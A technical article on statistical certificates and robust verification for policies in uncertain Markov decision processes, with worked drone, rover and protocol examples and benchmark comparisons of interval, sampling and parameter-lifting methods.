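Wilson's interval is little more than half as wide as Hoeffding's, but it relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate for such small error probabilities. If the true drift probability were just below 0.062, the drone would drift 100 times or more with a probability of nearly three in a million, which exceeds the allowance. The discrepancy is greater for rare events. If a transition occurs once in 1,000 tries, Wilson's lower end is about 0.00001, but a transition with a true probability just below that would still occur at least once in about 1% of such samples. An error of this size would seldom change a certificate noticeably. But the Clopper–Pearson interval is just as narrow in this example and needs no approximation, and Schnitzer and colleagues call it a suitable choice in their 2026 paper.

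Dividing γ among more transitions widens the intervals only slightly. Giving each of the 86,912 transitions in these experiments' drone model its own share would cut the allowance from one in a million to about one in a billion, but would make Hoeffding's interval just 21% wider. The number of tries affects the width more, and halving the width takes four times as many. If the drone has never tried an action in some state, the interval runs from just above 0 to 1. A model built from ten flights therefore holds with the same confidence as one built from a million, but its intervals are much wider.

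These calculations treat the number of tries as fixed. In real recordings it can depend on earlier outcomes, since a drone that has drifted may not return to the same cell. A strict approach is to decide in advance how many tries to use for each state and action, ignore any extras, and treat the transition as unknown if there are too few.

For the training environments, which need no guarantee, one method starts with a wide interval and weights it as if it came from a few imaginary moves. With a starting interval from 0 to 1 and a weight of ten moves, the drone's 1,000 moves produce an interval from 0.099 to 0.109. Schnitzer and colleagues set the weight to zero, which reduces the interval to the observed frequency.

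### A lower bound for each environment

The intervals define an interval MDP, which represents every MDP whose transition probabilities lie inside them. The lower bound L is the policy's lowest success probability over all these MDPs, and robust value iteration can compute it. If the true model is among them, V is at least L. So L exceeds V with probability at most γ.

For example, suppose a drone must cross three cells and crashes if it drifts in any of them. If the true drift probability is 0.1 in each cell, the drone crosses safely with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. Using the Clopper–Pearson upper end of 0.153 for each cell, the lower bound on this probability is 0.61. Using Hoeffding's upper end, it is 0.54.

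The certificate needs only a number that exceeds V with probability at most γ, so interval models are optional. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest statistical model checking as a substitute, which estimates a policy's performance from simulated or recorded runs. In its simplest form, the engineer runs the finished policy repeatedly in each held-out environment and counts the successes. If 71% of the runs succeed and γ = 10⁻⁴, an exact binomial calculation gives these lower bounds:

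| Runs in the environment | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.708 |

This direct method works even if the engineer cannot list the states or does not know which transitions are possible. It also suits policies with memory. In an interval model, adding memory allows the worst case to assign the same transition a different probability for each memory state. A real environment cannot do that, so the bound is too pessimistic.

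The direct method needs runs of the policy being certified. Interval models can use runs of any policy that tries the relevant actions, so an engineer can reuse the same recordings for several candidate policies. Schnitzer and colleagues also note that methods with no knowledge of the model are typically limited to requirements with a deadline, because an unfinished run might still reach the target. But an engineer who wants only a lower bound on reachability can safely count unfinished runs as failures.

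### Combining the bounds

Let λ be the lowest of the N lower bounds. If every bound is valid, the policy achieves at least λ in all the held-out environments and the ordinary held-out formula applies. But with 300 environments and γ = 10⁻⁴, the probability that every bound is valid is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97.0%, which is too low for a certificate with 99% confidence.

Theorem 1 of Schnitzer and colleagues solves this by tolerating a few invalid bounds. Suppose at most m of the N bounds are invalid. In every other environment, V ≥ L ≥ λ, so the policy falls short of λ in at most m of the held-out environments. The engineer does not know which ones these are, but does not need to. This is no worse than knowing V exactly and discarding the m worst results.

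The certificate can now fail in two ways. More than m bounds may be invalid, which has probability at most

q = Σ C(N, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)^(N−i), with the sum running from i = m + 1 to N.

Or the sample of environments may be unrepresentative. The formula for discarded results covers this case, but only β − q of the permitted error is left for it. The bound on the risk is therefore the solution ε of

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β − q, with the sum running from i = 0 to m.

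The theorem holds for every m. Nothing in the equation depends on the recorded data, so the engineer can try several values of m and keep the smallest ε. For N = 300, γ = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.01, the results are:

| Invalid bounds tolerated | Chance of more than that | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.96% | none, because q exceeds β |
| 1 | 0.044% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.0004% | 2.8% |
| 3 | negligible | 3.3% |

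Tolerating one invalid bound is best. Schnitzer and colleagues report 2.7%, which is close to the result for tolerating two. For their experiment on the Firewire protocol, with 150 held-out environments, the equation gives 4.4% for one invalid bound and 5.5% for two, and they report 5.5%. Their published bounds are therefore valid but somewhat larger than their theorem requires.

### A shorter argument

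Treating the lower bounds themselves as the measurements gives an even smaller bound, and the proof is short enough to check by hand. Schnitzer and colleagues do not use this argument.

Let L be the lower bound the engineer would compute after drawing one more environment and recording runs there in the same way as before. The engineer doesn't need to carry out this extra experiment. If L and the N existing bounds are independent and have the same distribution, the ordinary held-out formula applies directly to them, so with confidence 1 − β, the probability that L is below λ is at most 1 − β^(1/N).

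Now suppose that the policy falls short of λ in the new environment, so that V < λ. Either L is also below λ, or L is at least λ and therefore exceeds V. The second case means that L is invalid, which has probability at most γ. Adding the two probabilities gives

r(π, λ) ≤ 1 − β^(1/N) + γ.

For 300 environments and 99% confidence, this is 0.0152 + 0.0001, or about 1.5%, compared with 2.2% from Theorem 1.

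The difference arises because Theorem 1 subtracts the chance of invalid bounds from the permitted error β, which is already small. The shorter argument adds γ to the risk instead, so it can use a larger γ, which gives narrower intervals. With γ = 10⁻³, it gives 1.6%, while Theorem 1 gives about 3.0%.

This argument additionally assumes that all the lower bounds have the same distribution, so the engineer must use the same procedure in every environment. The procedure can include making fewer flights on stormy days, provided that the same rule applies to every day. If the engineer instead makes 10,000 flights in each of the first hundred environments and 100 in each of the rest, the bounds are still independent but have two different distributions. Theorem 1 still covers this case, because it requires only that the environments are independent draws and that each bound is invalid with probability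 at most γ, independently of the others. Neither argument covers a team that keeps flying on days with a low bound until the bound improves, because this can make individual bounds invalid more often than γ allows.

### Six benchmarks

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their method on six benchmarks. They drew 600 environments for each and used half for training and half for the certificate, except that Firewire had only 150 held-out environments. They recorded up to a million runs in each environment. The algorithm did not see the true transition probabilities, but they were available afterwards, so the table compares the certified level with the policy's true result in its worst environment. The last column shows how often the policy missed the certified level in 1,000 new environments.

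| Benchmark | Quantity | True worst result | Certified level | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | probability of safe arrival | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.3% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | probability of safe arrival | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.4% |
| Vehicle with two unreliable channels | probability of reaching the goal | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.4% |
| Firewire | probability that the policy minimises | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.4% |
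| Betting game | expected coins after eight bets | 30.78 | 30.65 | 0.5% |
| Chain | expected steps, which the policy minimises | 127.2 | 128.0 | 0.2% |

With this much data, the certified level is within about 1% of the true worst result in every benchmark, so not knowing the transition probabilities weakens the guarantee very little.

The observed risks are close to 1/301, or 0.33%, the average risk expected with 300 held-out environments if the lower bounds are almost exact. Requiring 99% confidence raises this to 1.5%, and allowing for invalid bounds accounts for the rest of the 2.7%. One trial per benchmark is too few to test the confidence level, which would require repeating the whole procedure hundreds of times.

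Schnitzer and colleagues also discarded the 5 or 10 worst held-out environments. The results for the drone are below, with recomputed bounds for comparison.

| Environments discarded | Published bound | Theorem with one invalid bound tolerated | Shorter argument | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 5.7% |

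The bound tightens relative to the observed risk as more environments are discarded, from nine times that risk with none discarded to 1.3 times with ten. The published table lists the risks but not the higher levels that discarding achieves, so it does not show whether those levels justify the added risk.

The proof of Theorem 2, which covers discarded samples, has a small gap. It calculates the chance of too many invalid bounds as if the choice of environments to discard were independent of whether their bounds are valid. But an invalid bound is one that is too high, and the engineer discards the lowest bounds, so invalid bounds are more likely to remain. Counting the invalid bounds among all N environments fixes the proof and changes the drone's figures by less than 0.01 percentage points.

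The certificate works equally well for bad policies. On the vehicle benchmark, the policy from meta-reinforcement learning succeeded with probability 0.0002 in its worst environment, and the method certified that value. On the chain, meta-reinforcement learning did far better than merged interval models, with 127 expected steps instead of 485. The main results are for the best policy on each benchmark. An engineer who uses the same held-out environments to pick the best of several candidates has to divide β among the candidates. With five candidates, the bound from Theorem 1 rises from 2.2% to 2.9%.

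The main practical obstacle is the amount of data needed. If a flight takes ten minutes, a million flights take 19 years, and the weather would have to stay the same throughout. That much data can come only from a simulator or from a fast system such as a communication protocol. A team that can make 1,000 flights a day would have to accept a much lower certified level (see the table of lower bounds for repeated runs).

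### Pooling the counts

Shared parameters can reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a zone has 50 cells with the same unknown drift probability, and the drone has made 20 moves in each. For an estimate of 0.1 from a single cell, Hoeffding's interval at an error probability of one in a million runs from 0 to 0.70, which is almost useless. Because the cells share one probability, their counts can be added. With 1,000 moves and the same estimate of 0.1, the interval runs from 0.015 to 0.185 and is valid for every cell in the zone.

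This technique, called parameter tying, also reduces the number of intervals that have to share γ, since each distinct expression needs only one. A transition probability that the engineer already knows needs no interval. Schnitzer and colleagues used these techniques in all six main experiments, so the close match between 0.710 and 0.711 depends on knowing which transitions share a parameter, whereas the basic method requires only the graph.

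Pooling counts is justified only if the expressions are identical. The Mars rover's commands get through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ depend on the rover's position, so adding the counts from two positions would be wrong.

### Projecting intervals onto the parameters

In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer and colleagues also use these looser connections. They pool the counts for identical expressions and compute an interval for each expression. They then keep only the region of θ values for which every expression lies within its interval. If every interval contains the true probability, this region contains the true θ.

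For example, suppose that the rover has sent commands from two positions:

- at A, 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ lies between 0.70 and 0.74
- at B, 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ lies between 0.50 and 0.54

At a third position C, which the rover has never visited, a command gets through with probability 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂. This is the average of the probabilities at A and B, so it must lie between 0.60 and 0.64. A method that treats the positions separately could only bound it between 0 and 1.

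The policy's worst case over this region is hard to compute exactly, because the same θ must apply in every state. Finding the best policy for such a set is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore offer three approximations, each of which enlarges the set of models but still yields a valid lower bound.

The local projection is the tightest. It takes the worst θ in the region separately for each state and action, which requires solving a linear program for every state and action in each round of value iteration. The expression-wise projection computes the lowest and highest value of each expression over the region once, then uses these bounds in an ordinary interval model. In the example, it gives the interval from 0.60 to 0.64 for C.

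The parameter-wise projection needs even less computation, because it computes a separate range for each parameter. In the example, θ₁ lies between 0.753 and 0.820 and θ₂ between 0.420 and 0.487. These ranges allow both parameters to be high at once, which the region rules out, so the interval for C widens to 0.587–0.653. Even for A, which the rover has visited, the projected interval of 0.687–0.753 is wider than the one obtained directly from the data. The engineer can avoid this loss by keeping the overlap of the old and new intervals.

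If an expression contains products of parameters, the constraints are no longer linear. Schnitzer and colleagues replace each product with four linear inequalities, known as McCormick envelopes, that enclose it. For two parameters between 0.4 and 0.6, the envelope allows the product at the midpoint to be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.26, while the true value is 0.25. Narrower parameter ranges give a tighter envelope, so the algorithm alternates between narrowing the ranges and tightening the envelope.

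### Results of the 2026 method

The experiments used 100,000 runs from a single unknown environment and a confidence of 99.9%. Each method computed lower and upper bounds on the performance of the true model's optimal policy. The table shows four of the 18 test cases.

| Benchmark | Pooled counts only | Parameter-wise | Expression-wise | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 39,028 states | 0.745–0.906 | 0.679–0.918 | 0.805–0.865 | 0.814–0.858 |
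| Mars rover, 191,868 states | 0–0.797 | 0.177–0.833 | 0.488–0.515 | over two hours |
| Betting game, 13,500 states | 14.4–65.3 | 25.8–28.7 | 25.8–28.7 | 25.8–28.7 |
| Parallel betting, 151,556 states | 13–110 | 25.4–31.7 | over two hours | over two hours |

The gain is largest for the rover. This model has six parameters but 643 different expressions, so pooling leaves hundreds of separate intervals, and the success probability they guarantee is zero. With the same data, the expression-wise projection guarantees 0.488. The projection took 115 seconds, compared with 92 for pooling alone.

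The expression-wise projection is the best general choice, as Schnitzer and colleagues also conclude. On the aircraft benchmark, it was nearly as tight as the local projection and took 40 seconds instead of 353. It fails when there are too many expressions, because each one requires two linear programs. On the large parallel betting game, which has 185,209 expressions, only the parameter-wise projection improved on pooling within the two-hour limit.

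One row of the published results must contain an error. For a medium-sized glider model, pooling alone gives bounds of 62.3 and 20,001, while the expression-wise projection gives 58.8 and 59.1. The second range should lie inside the first, because the paper proves that the projection can only shrink the set of models.

In a second set of experiments, the algorithm chose its own runs. Whenever the number of times it had tried an action in some state doubled, it rebuilt the model and switched to the policy that would be best if the remaining uncertainty were resolved in its favour. This directed the runs towards promising actions it had not yet tried enough. To reach the same guarantee, it needed up to ten times fewer runs with the local projection than with pooling alone.

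The 2026 paper concerns one unknown environment, but its lower bounds also meet the requirements of the two-layer certificate. An engineer could compute such a bound for each held-out environment with γ = 10⁻⁴ and combine the bounds as before. Narrower intervals would raise λ without changing the risk bound, which depends only on N, γ and β.

The projection can also expose a mistake in the model. Suppose the rover did visit C and the data put the success probability there between 0.70 and 0.74. No values of θ₁ and θ₂ fit both this interval and those at A and B, so the region is empty. At 99.9% confidence, this happens with probability at most 0.1% if the expressions are right. An empty region is therefore strong evidence that they are wrong, for example because a third channel exists or a hill blocks the signal at C. The separate intervals for A, B and C would not have revealed the conflict.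 Schnitzer and colleagues recommend falling back on those intervals when the region is empty, because they do not depend on how the expressions relate to one another.

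## Robust verification, and how to choose between it and sampling

Robust verification proves that a policy satisfies V(π, θ) ≥ λ for every θ in a given set. It needs neither sampled models nor a distribution over them, so the claim has no ε. It has no β either if the set comes from known physical limits instead of data. The drawback is that the least favourable model in the set determines λ, even if that model almost never occurs.

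### Robust value iteration

The standard tool for robust verification is the interval MDP from the previous section, which represents every MDP whose transition probabilities lie within given bounds. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also requires the lower bound of every existing transition to be positive, so that all these MDPs have the same graph.

Robust value iteration computes the highest success probability that a policy can guarantee in all of them:

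1. Give target states the value 1 and all other states the value 0.
2. For each state and action, order the possible next states from the lowest current value to the highest.
3. Give each next state its lower bound.
4. Distribute the remaining probability in that order, filling each next state up to its upper bound before moving on.
5. Average the values of the next states with these probabilities.
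6. Give each state the highest average among its actions. Return to step 2 until the values settle.

Steps 2 to 5 find the worst probabilities for one action, which is known as the inner problem. The greedy order is correct because moving probability from a lower-valued state to a higher-valued one always raises the average.

The drone at the gap from earlier shows the procedure at work. Dashing succeeds with probability 0.7. Creeping leaves the drone at the gap with probability θ, reaches the goal with probability 0.9(1 − θ) and crashes with probability 0.1(1 − θ). Suppose that θ lies between 0.3 and 0.5. After one round the gap has the value 0.7, from dashing. In the second round, the inner problem for creeping is:

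| Next state | Value | Interval | Lower bound | Added | Worst probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Gap | 0.7 | 0.30–0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 1 | 0.45–0.63 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.80, which leaves 0.20 to distribute. The algorithm adds 0.02 to the crash state, which brings it to its upper bound, and the other 0.18 to the gap. The goal stays at its lower bound. The worst average is 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.45 = 0.786, which is better than dashing, so it becomes the gap's new value. The next two rounds give 0.827 and 0.847, and the values approach 0.865. In larger models the order of the next states can change as their values change, so the algorithm sorts them again in every round.

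The result of 0.865 is too low. Creeping succeeds with probability 0.9 for every θ in the range, because when the drone moves, it is nine times as likely to reach the goal as to crash. The intervals do not preserve this ratio, so the worst case combines the lowest probability of reaching the goal with the highest probability of crashing.

The error can also change the policy. If θ can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, the intervals are wider and the worst-case success probability of always creeping drops to 0.56. The robust policy therefore dashes and guarantees 0.7, although creeping would succeed with probability 0.9 in every real model.

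### Two forms of rectangularity

Robust value iteration can treat each action separately because the worst probabilities for one action place no restriction on those for another. This assumption is called (s, a)-rectangularity. Formally, the set of models contains every combination of permitted distributions, one for each state-action pair. Interval MDPs always have this property.

S-rectangularity is a weaker assumption that requires independence only between states, so the distributions for different actions in one state may be linked. The two-route example satisfies it because its two linked actions belong to the same state. An s-rectangular analysis therefore still guarantees 0.5 for the fifty-fifty policy, while an (s, a)-rectangular analysis guarantees only 0.2.

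With (s, a)-rectangular intervals, some deterministic memoryless policy is always optimal. With s-rectangular sets, the best policy may have to randomise, as it does in the two-route example. Each update also requires solving a small game between the action probabilities and θ, whereas with intervals it requires sorting a list.

Both assumptions turn a problem about the whole model into small problems at single states. The policy search is NP-hard in general for sets that link different states (see the previous section). Rectangularity also makes the answer exact for the given set. The value of 0.865 at the gap is the true worst case of the interval model, attained by an MDP within the intervals that has probabilities 0.07, 0.48 and 0.45. It is pessimistic only because the real drone can never face that MDP.

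### Two gates in sequence

The loss can be much greater when one parameter affects several states. Suppose a drone must pass two gates in a row, and a wind that helps at one hinders at the other. The drone passes the first gate with probability θ and the second with probability 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of passing both is θ(1 − θ), which has its minimum of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at either end of the range.

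In the interval model, each gate has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, so the worst case is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which would require θ to be 0.2 at the first gate and 0.8 at the second. Assuming only s-rectangularity does not help, because the two gates are different states. The error grows with the length of the route. For ten alternating gates, the true worst case is about 1 in 10,000, while the interval model gives about 1 in 10 million.

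But if the wind can turn between the gates, θ can be 0.2 at the first and 0.8 at the second. The interval result of 0.04 is then correct, and 0.16 is too optimistic. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a book-length introduction with the same title as the survey, has a section on such time-varying probabilities.

The gap also disappears if both gates have success probability θ. Both analyses then give a worst case of 0.04, because the same value of θ is worst at both gates. Intervals are pessimistic when changing a shared parameter raises the success probability at one gate and lowers it at the other.

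### Parameter lifting

Splitting the range of θ into smaller pieces recovers most of the precision that the intervals lose. In a narrow piece, even an imaginary opponent who may choose θ separately at each gate can do little harm. Parameter lifting, which *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* introduced in 2016, uses this idea. It applies to a parametric Markov chain, which is what a parametric MDP becomes once the policy is fixed.

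The method has two steps, which *Finding an ε-close Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2023) describes as relaxation and substitution. Relaxation gives each state its own copy of every parameter. Substitution replaces each copy with a choice between the lowest and the highest value in the piece. The result is an ordinary MDP in which the opponent makes the choices. A standard model checker can find the lowest and highest success probabilities these choices produce.

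If the lowest is at least λ, every θ in the piece meets the requirement. If the highest is below λ, none does. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", and the algorithm splits the piece and tries again. For the two gates, cutting the range into k equal pieces gives a lower bound of 0.16 − 0.12/k:

| Pieces | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.145 |
| 16 | 0.1525 |

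Proving λ = 0.15 takes 12 pieces if they are all the same size. An algorithm that halves only the undecided pieces needs eight, because it soon settles the middle of the range and then mostly splits pieces near the ends. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* explains that the error vanishes as the pieces shrink, because the opponent's two options become almost the same.

Replacing a parameter with its two extreme values is valid only if each transition probability is highest and lowest at the ends of the parameter's range. This holds for θ and 1 − θ but not for θ(1 − θ), which peaks in the middle. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) extends the method to continuous-time models and adds auxiliary parameters where needed to preserve this condition.

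The number of parameters is the main limit. Halving the range of each of n parameters once produces 2ⁿ pieces. That is 32,768 pieces for 15 parameters and a 271-digit number for the drone's 900. According to Jansen and colleagues, parameter lifting works very well if the links between transitions have little influence or if there are at most about 15 parameters. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) combines splitting with finer abstractions, which discard less information about the links. For example, if the engineer merges the two gates into one step with success probability θ(1 − θ), computing the range of that expression gives 0.16 to 0.25 without any splitting.

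If the claim is about a single policy, the engineer should fix that policy before splitting the parameter region. If the policy is still open, lifting a parametric MDP produces a game between the policy and the opponent, and solving this game separately in each piece of the region may give a different policy for each. An operator could use those policies only by measuring θ accurately enough to know which piece contains it, so the result would be a per-model guarantee.

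### Exact formulas

A closed formula for V(π, θ) preserves every dependency between the transition probabilities. For the two gates it is θ(1 − θ), and finding its minimum takes one line of algebra. In larger models, the formula is a ratio of two polynomials. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* that these can have exponentially many terms. For example, if a route has 30 gates and each opens with probability ½(xᵢ + yᵢ), with all parameters distinct, multiplying out the product gives about a billion terms. Some tools store such formulas in a more compact factored form, but the engineer still has to minimise the formula, which is hard when there are many parameters or the polynomials have a high degree.

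If the policy may depend on θ, there is a different formula for each policy, and the best policy can change from one part of the parameter range to another. Chi and colleagues illustrate this with a cloud service that admits a request with probability θ₁ and then either repairs a fault locally or moves the request to a backup machine. Local repair succeeds at once with probability θ₂. The overall success probabilities of the two policies are

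- repair: θ₁θ₂ / (1 − θ₁² + θ₁²θ₂)
- move: θ₁²(1 − θ₂) / (1 − θ₁θ₂ + θ₁²θ₂)

At θ₁ = 0.7, moving is better when θ₂ = 0.2, where it succeeds with probability 0.41, and repairing is better when θ₂ = 0.6, where it succeeds with probability 0.52. An exact method has to find the formulas and the boundary between the regions where each action is better, and a model with thousands of decisions can have very many regions.

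### Polynomial approximations

Liu, Turrini and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models*, replace the exact formula with a simple polynomial. They draw values of θ, compute the success probability for each with a model checker, and use linear programming to find the polynomial whose largest error on the samples is smallest. That largest error becomes the error margin. With confidence 1 − β, the polynomial is within the margin of the true value for all but a share ε of the parameter values, provided that

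N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + c + 1),

where c is the number of coefficients. Liu and colleagues treated Markov chains and reported that their tool could handle more benchmarks than the exact methods in PRISM and Storm. Later work extended the method to MDPs, using the best policy for each sampled model. In that form it supports only a per-model claim.

With ε = β = 0.05, the repair policy in the cloud example requires 280 samples for a linear polynomial and 400 for a quadratic one. Chi and colleagues obtained error margins of 0.090 for the linear polynomial and 0.034 for the quadratic. A second draw of samples gave 0.098 and 0.038, so the margin depends on which samples are drawn.

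These approximations keep the links between transitions, because the model checker computes each sampled value from a single θ. But they prove nothing about the worst case, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee leaves out a share ε of the parameter values, and the worst θ could be among them.

Even as a statistical lower bound, the polynomial can be weak. The repair policy does worst at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.2, where it succeeds with probability 0.041. Subtracting the margin from the polynomial there gives −0.18 for the linear version and −0.02 for the quadratic one, which are useless as lower bounds on a probability. If the engineer needs only a performance level for a fixed policy, the lowest of 59 sampled values is enough at the same ε and β. Unlike that single value, the polynomial shows which conditions are good and which are bad, so an engineer can plot it or look for the region where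 the policy needs improvement.

This method needs more samples when there are more parameters, unlike the held-out certificate. A linear polynomial in 900 parameters needs 36,200 samples at ε = β = 0.05, and a quadratic one needs over 16 million.

The 2026 paper also adds a search for the best or worst θ, using an algorithm called DIRECT (from "dividing rectangles"). DIRECT evaluates the centre of each rectangle in the parameter space and then divides the most promising rectangles further. The search gives a guarantee only if the engineer knows a Lipschitz constant, which is a bound on how fast the success probability can change with θ. For the two gates this constant is 0.6. If DIRECT divides the range into three and evaluates the centres 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the lowest value is 0.21. No point is more than 0.1 from a centre, so the success probability is at least 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15 everywhere.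 Parameter lifting needed eight pieces for the same conclusion. But the engineer seldom knows a useful Lipschitz constant for a realistic model, and without one DIRECT can find a bad θ but cannot prove that none exists.

Chi and colleagues compared DIRECT with their earlier optimiser, which uses the sampled polynomial, on 2,997 benchmarks. DIRECT solved fewer of them, but where both methods succeeded, it was usually faster and often found a slightly better value, though most of the differences were within the error margin.

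### A comparison on benchmarks

Rickard and colleagues compared three methods on the same sets of 200 samples, with β = 10⁻⁵: a separate policy for each model, the single policy from their subgradient method, and the single policy from the merged interval model. The table shows the level each method reported, with the running time in seconds in brackets. The time limit was one hour, or two days for the drone.

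| Benchmark | Parameters | Per-model policies | Subgradient policy | Interval policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Higher is better* | | | | |
| Drone, uniform wind | 900 | 0.301 (978) | 0.195 (85,719) | 0.065 (238) |
| Drone, more wind towards the west | 900 | 0.198 (804) | 0.102 (58,612) | 0.012 (210) |
| Drone, more wind towards the north | 900 | 0.564 (811) | 0.444 (92,440) | 0.050 (196) |
| Retransmission protocol | 2 | timed out | 0.985 (923) | 0.985 (383) |
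| Toy model, 4 states | 4 | 0.326 (0.1) | 0.325 (9) | 0.323 (1.5) |
| *Lower is better* | | | | |
| Consensus, 153 states | 2 | 0.967 (1) | 0.967 (4) | 0.967 (3) |
| Consensus, 2,793 states | 2 | 0.996 (136) | 0.996 (202) | 0.996 (76) |
| Consensus, 22,656 states | 4 | timed out | timed out | 0.936 (1,887) |
| Vehicle, 379 states | 2 | 0.834 (4) | 0.884 (218) | 0.923 (9) |
| Vehicle, 379 states | 4 | 0.700 (5) | 0.720 (76) | 0.721 (9) |
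| Vehicle, 1,850 states | 4 | 0.446 (51) | 0.526 (109) | 0.524 (50) |

For the drone under the uniform wind distribution, the subgradient policy took 360 times as long to compute as the interval policy. The per-model policies look best, but they require knowing θ. To show what happens without that knowledge, Rickard and colleagues computed a policy for one day's weather and applied it to another day's. The policy missed the level of 0.301 in 75% of new models, and the corresponding figures for the other two wind distributions were 80% and 76%.

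The methods give almost the same results on several other benchmarks. In the toy model, each state-action pair has its own parameter, so there are no links between pairs for the intervals to discard. In the retransmission protocol, a less reliable channel is probably harmful at every step, as with two gates that both have success probability θ. In the two smaller consensus models, even knowing θ brings no visible benefit.

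The vehicle results fit the same explanation. With two parameters for the whole model, the interval policy's level is 0.039 worse than the subgradient policy's, but with four parameters it is only 0.001 worse. In the largest vehicle model, the interval policy is slightly better. It keeps the probability at or below 0.524 in every sample, while the subgradient method reported 0.526, so the subgradient method had not found the best single policy.

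### What the interval policy's risk bound means

An interval model built from samples covers only the range between the lowest and highest sampled probabilities, so a new model can fall outside it. For one continuous parameter and 200 samples, this happens with probability 2/201, or about 1%. If the drone's 900 parameters varied independently and continuously, more than 99.9% of new models would lie outside the range of at least one parameter.

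In Rickard and colleagues' tests, the drone's interval policy nevertheless fell below its level in only 1.5% of new models for uniform wind and in at most 0.1% for the other two distributions. The interval analysis assumes the worst values everywhere at once, but a new model almost never has them all, though it may be slightly outside the range in a few places.

The theoretical risk bound is 100% only because of how Rickard and colleagues count support samples for interval models, so it isn't evidence that the policy is unreliable. Evaluating the policy on 200 held-out models instead, with the lowest result as λ, would give a risk bound of 5.6% at the same confidence.

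For uniform wind, however, this new λ would probably be lower than 0.065. If 1.5% of models fall below 0.065, the probability that none of 200 does so is about 5%. If the engineer instead fixes λ = 0.065 in advance and three of the 200 models fall below it, as expected at this rate, the risk bound is 9%. The guaranteed success probability for one mission is then 0.91 × 0.065 ≈ 0.06. The subgradient policy has a level of 0.195 and a risk bound of 24.5%, which gives a guarantee of about 0.15. For this drone, the interval method produces a poor policy as well as a poor bound. With the other two winds, held-out tests could well raise the level, because the policy almost never fell below it.

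### Criteria for choosing

A sampling certificate requires a distribution that the engineer can defend. A drone team with thirty years of weather records has one. A team sending a rover to an unexplored crater may know only what slopes and surfaces are physically possible, which suggests using robust verification. But the engineer must also justify the set of possible models. If θ in the two-gate example could range from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of 0.2 to 0.8, the worst case would drop from 0.16 to 0.09. The proof does not apply to values outside the set.

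The choice also depends on how rare the feared models are. A storm that occurs on one day in ten years has only an 8% chance of appearing among 300 randomly chosen days, and a policy can fail in it and still satisfy a certificate with a risk of 1%. If such a failure is unacceptable, the storm belongs in a robust analysis. But Badings and colleagues point out that a drone may be able to fly in most weather even though no policy succeeds in a rare storm. Requiring success in every model would then rule out a useful drone. If the operator can keep the drone on the ground during storms, the engineer can leave them out of the set.

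Robust results can also be pessimistic when no parameters are shared. Suppose a drone's route has 20 gates, and the probability of passing each gate is a separate parameter drawn independently and uniformly between 0.8 and 1. The worst-case success probability is exactly 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, but in about 99% of models the drone succeeds with a probability of at least 0.06. The success probability approaches the worst case only when all 20 parameters are near their lowest values. The drone model has 900 parameters, so this effect probably explains part of its low interval result.

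An adversary is a strong reason to prefer a robust proof. Someone who wants to jam a network protocol can study the released code and choose the loss rate that does the most damage, so the bad 1% of models could occur every time. A proof for all loss rates up to some maximum still holds if the attacker cannot exceed that maximum. Gradual changes in the climate or equipment also invalidate a certificate based on last decade's distribution, but not a proof whose set still contains the new conditions. If θ can change during a run, the independent choices in an interval model may describe the system more accurately than a single fixed θ.

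When transitions depend strongly on shared parameters, sampling is preferable, or parameter lifting if there are few parameters. The engineer can quickly check how much this dependence matters by evaluating the interval policy in each sampled model and comparing the lowest result with the interval level. If the two are close, the intervals have lowered this policy's guarantee only slightly. A large difference indicates that the interval worst case relies on combinations of transition probabilities that are improbable or that the shared parameters rule out. This check does not show whether another policy would do better, so it is useful to run the subgradient method briefly as well.

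The interval method has the advantage in computing time. It took less than four minutes for each drone model, and it was the only one of the three methods to finish on the largest consensus model. In the sampling approach, optimising a single policy over many models takes more computing time than the held-out check.

### Combining proofs and samples

The simplest way to combine robust verification with sampling is to compute a policy by a robust method and certify it on held-out models. Pessimistic intervals may then worsen the policy, but they do not invalidate the certificate. The engineer can also compute several candidates, such as an interval policy and a subgradient policy, and choose between them on the training models before certifying the chosen one on the held-out models.

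A second way to combine the two methods is to prove that the policy meets its requirement under ordinary conditions and use samples to estimate how often conditions are ordinary. The engineer chooses a region R of parameter values and proves, for instance by parameter lifting, that V(π, θ) ≥ λ everywhere in R. The risk is then at most the probability that θ lies outside R. If two of 300 independently recorded days fall outside R, this probability is at most 2.8% at 99% confidence, provided the engineer chose R before looking at those days. Testing whether a day lies in R requires no model checking. If new weather data change the distribution, the engineer only has to repeat this count, because the proof about R remains valid.

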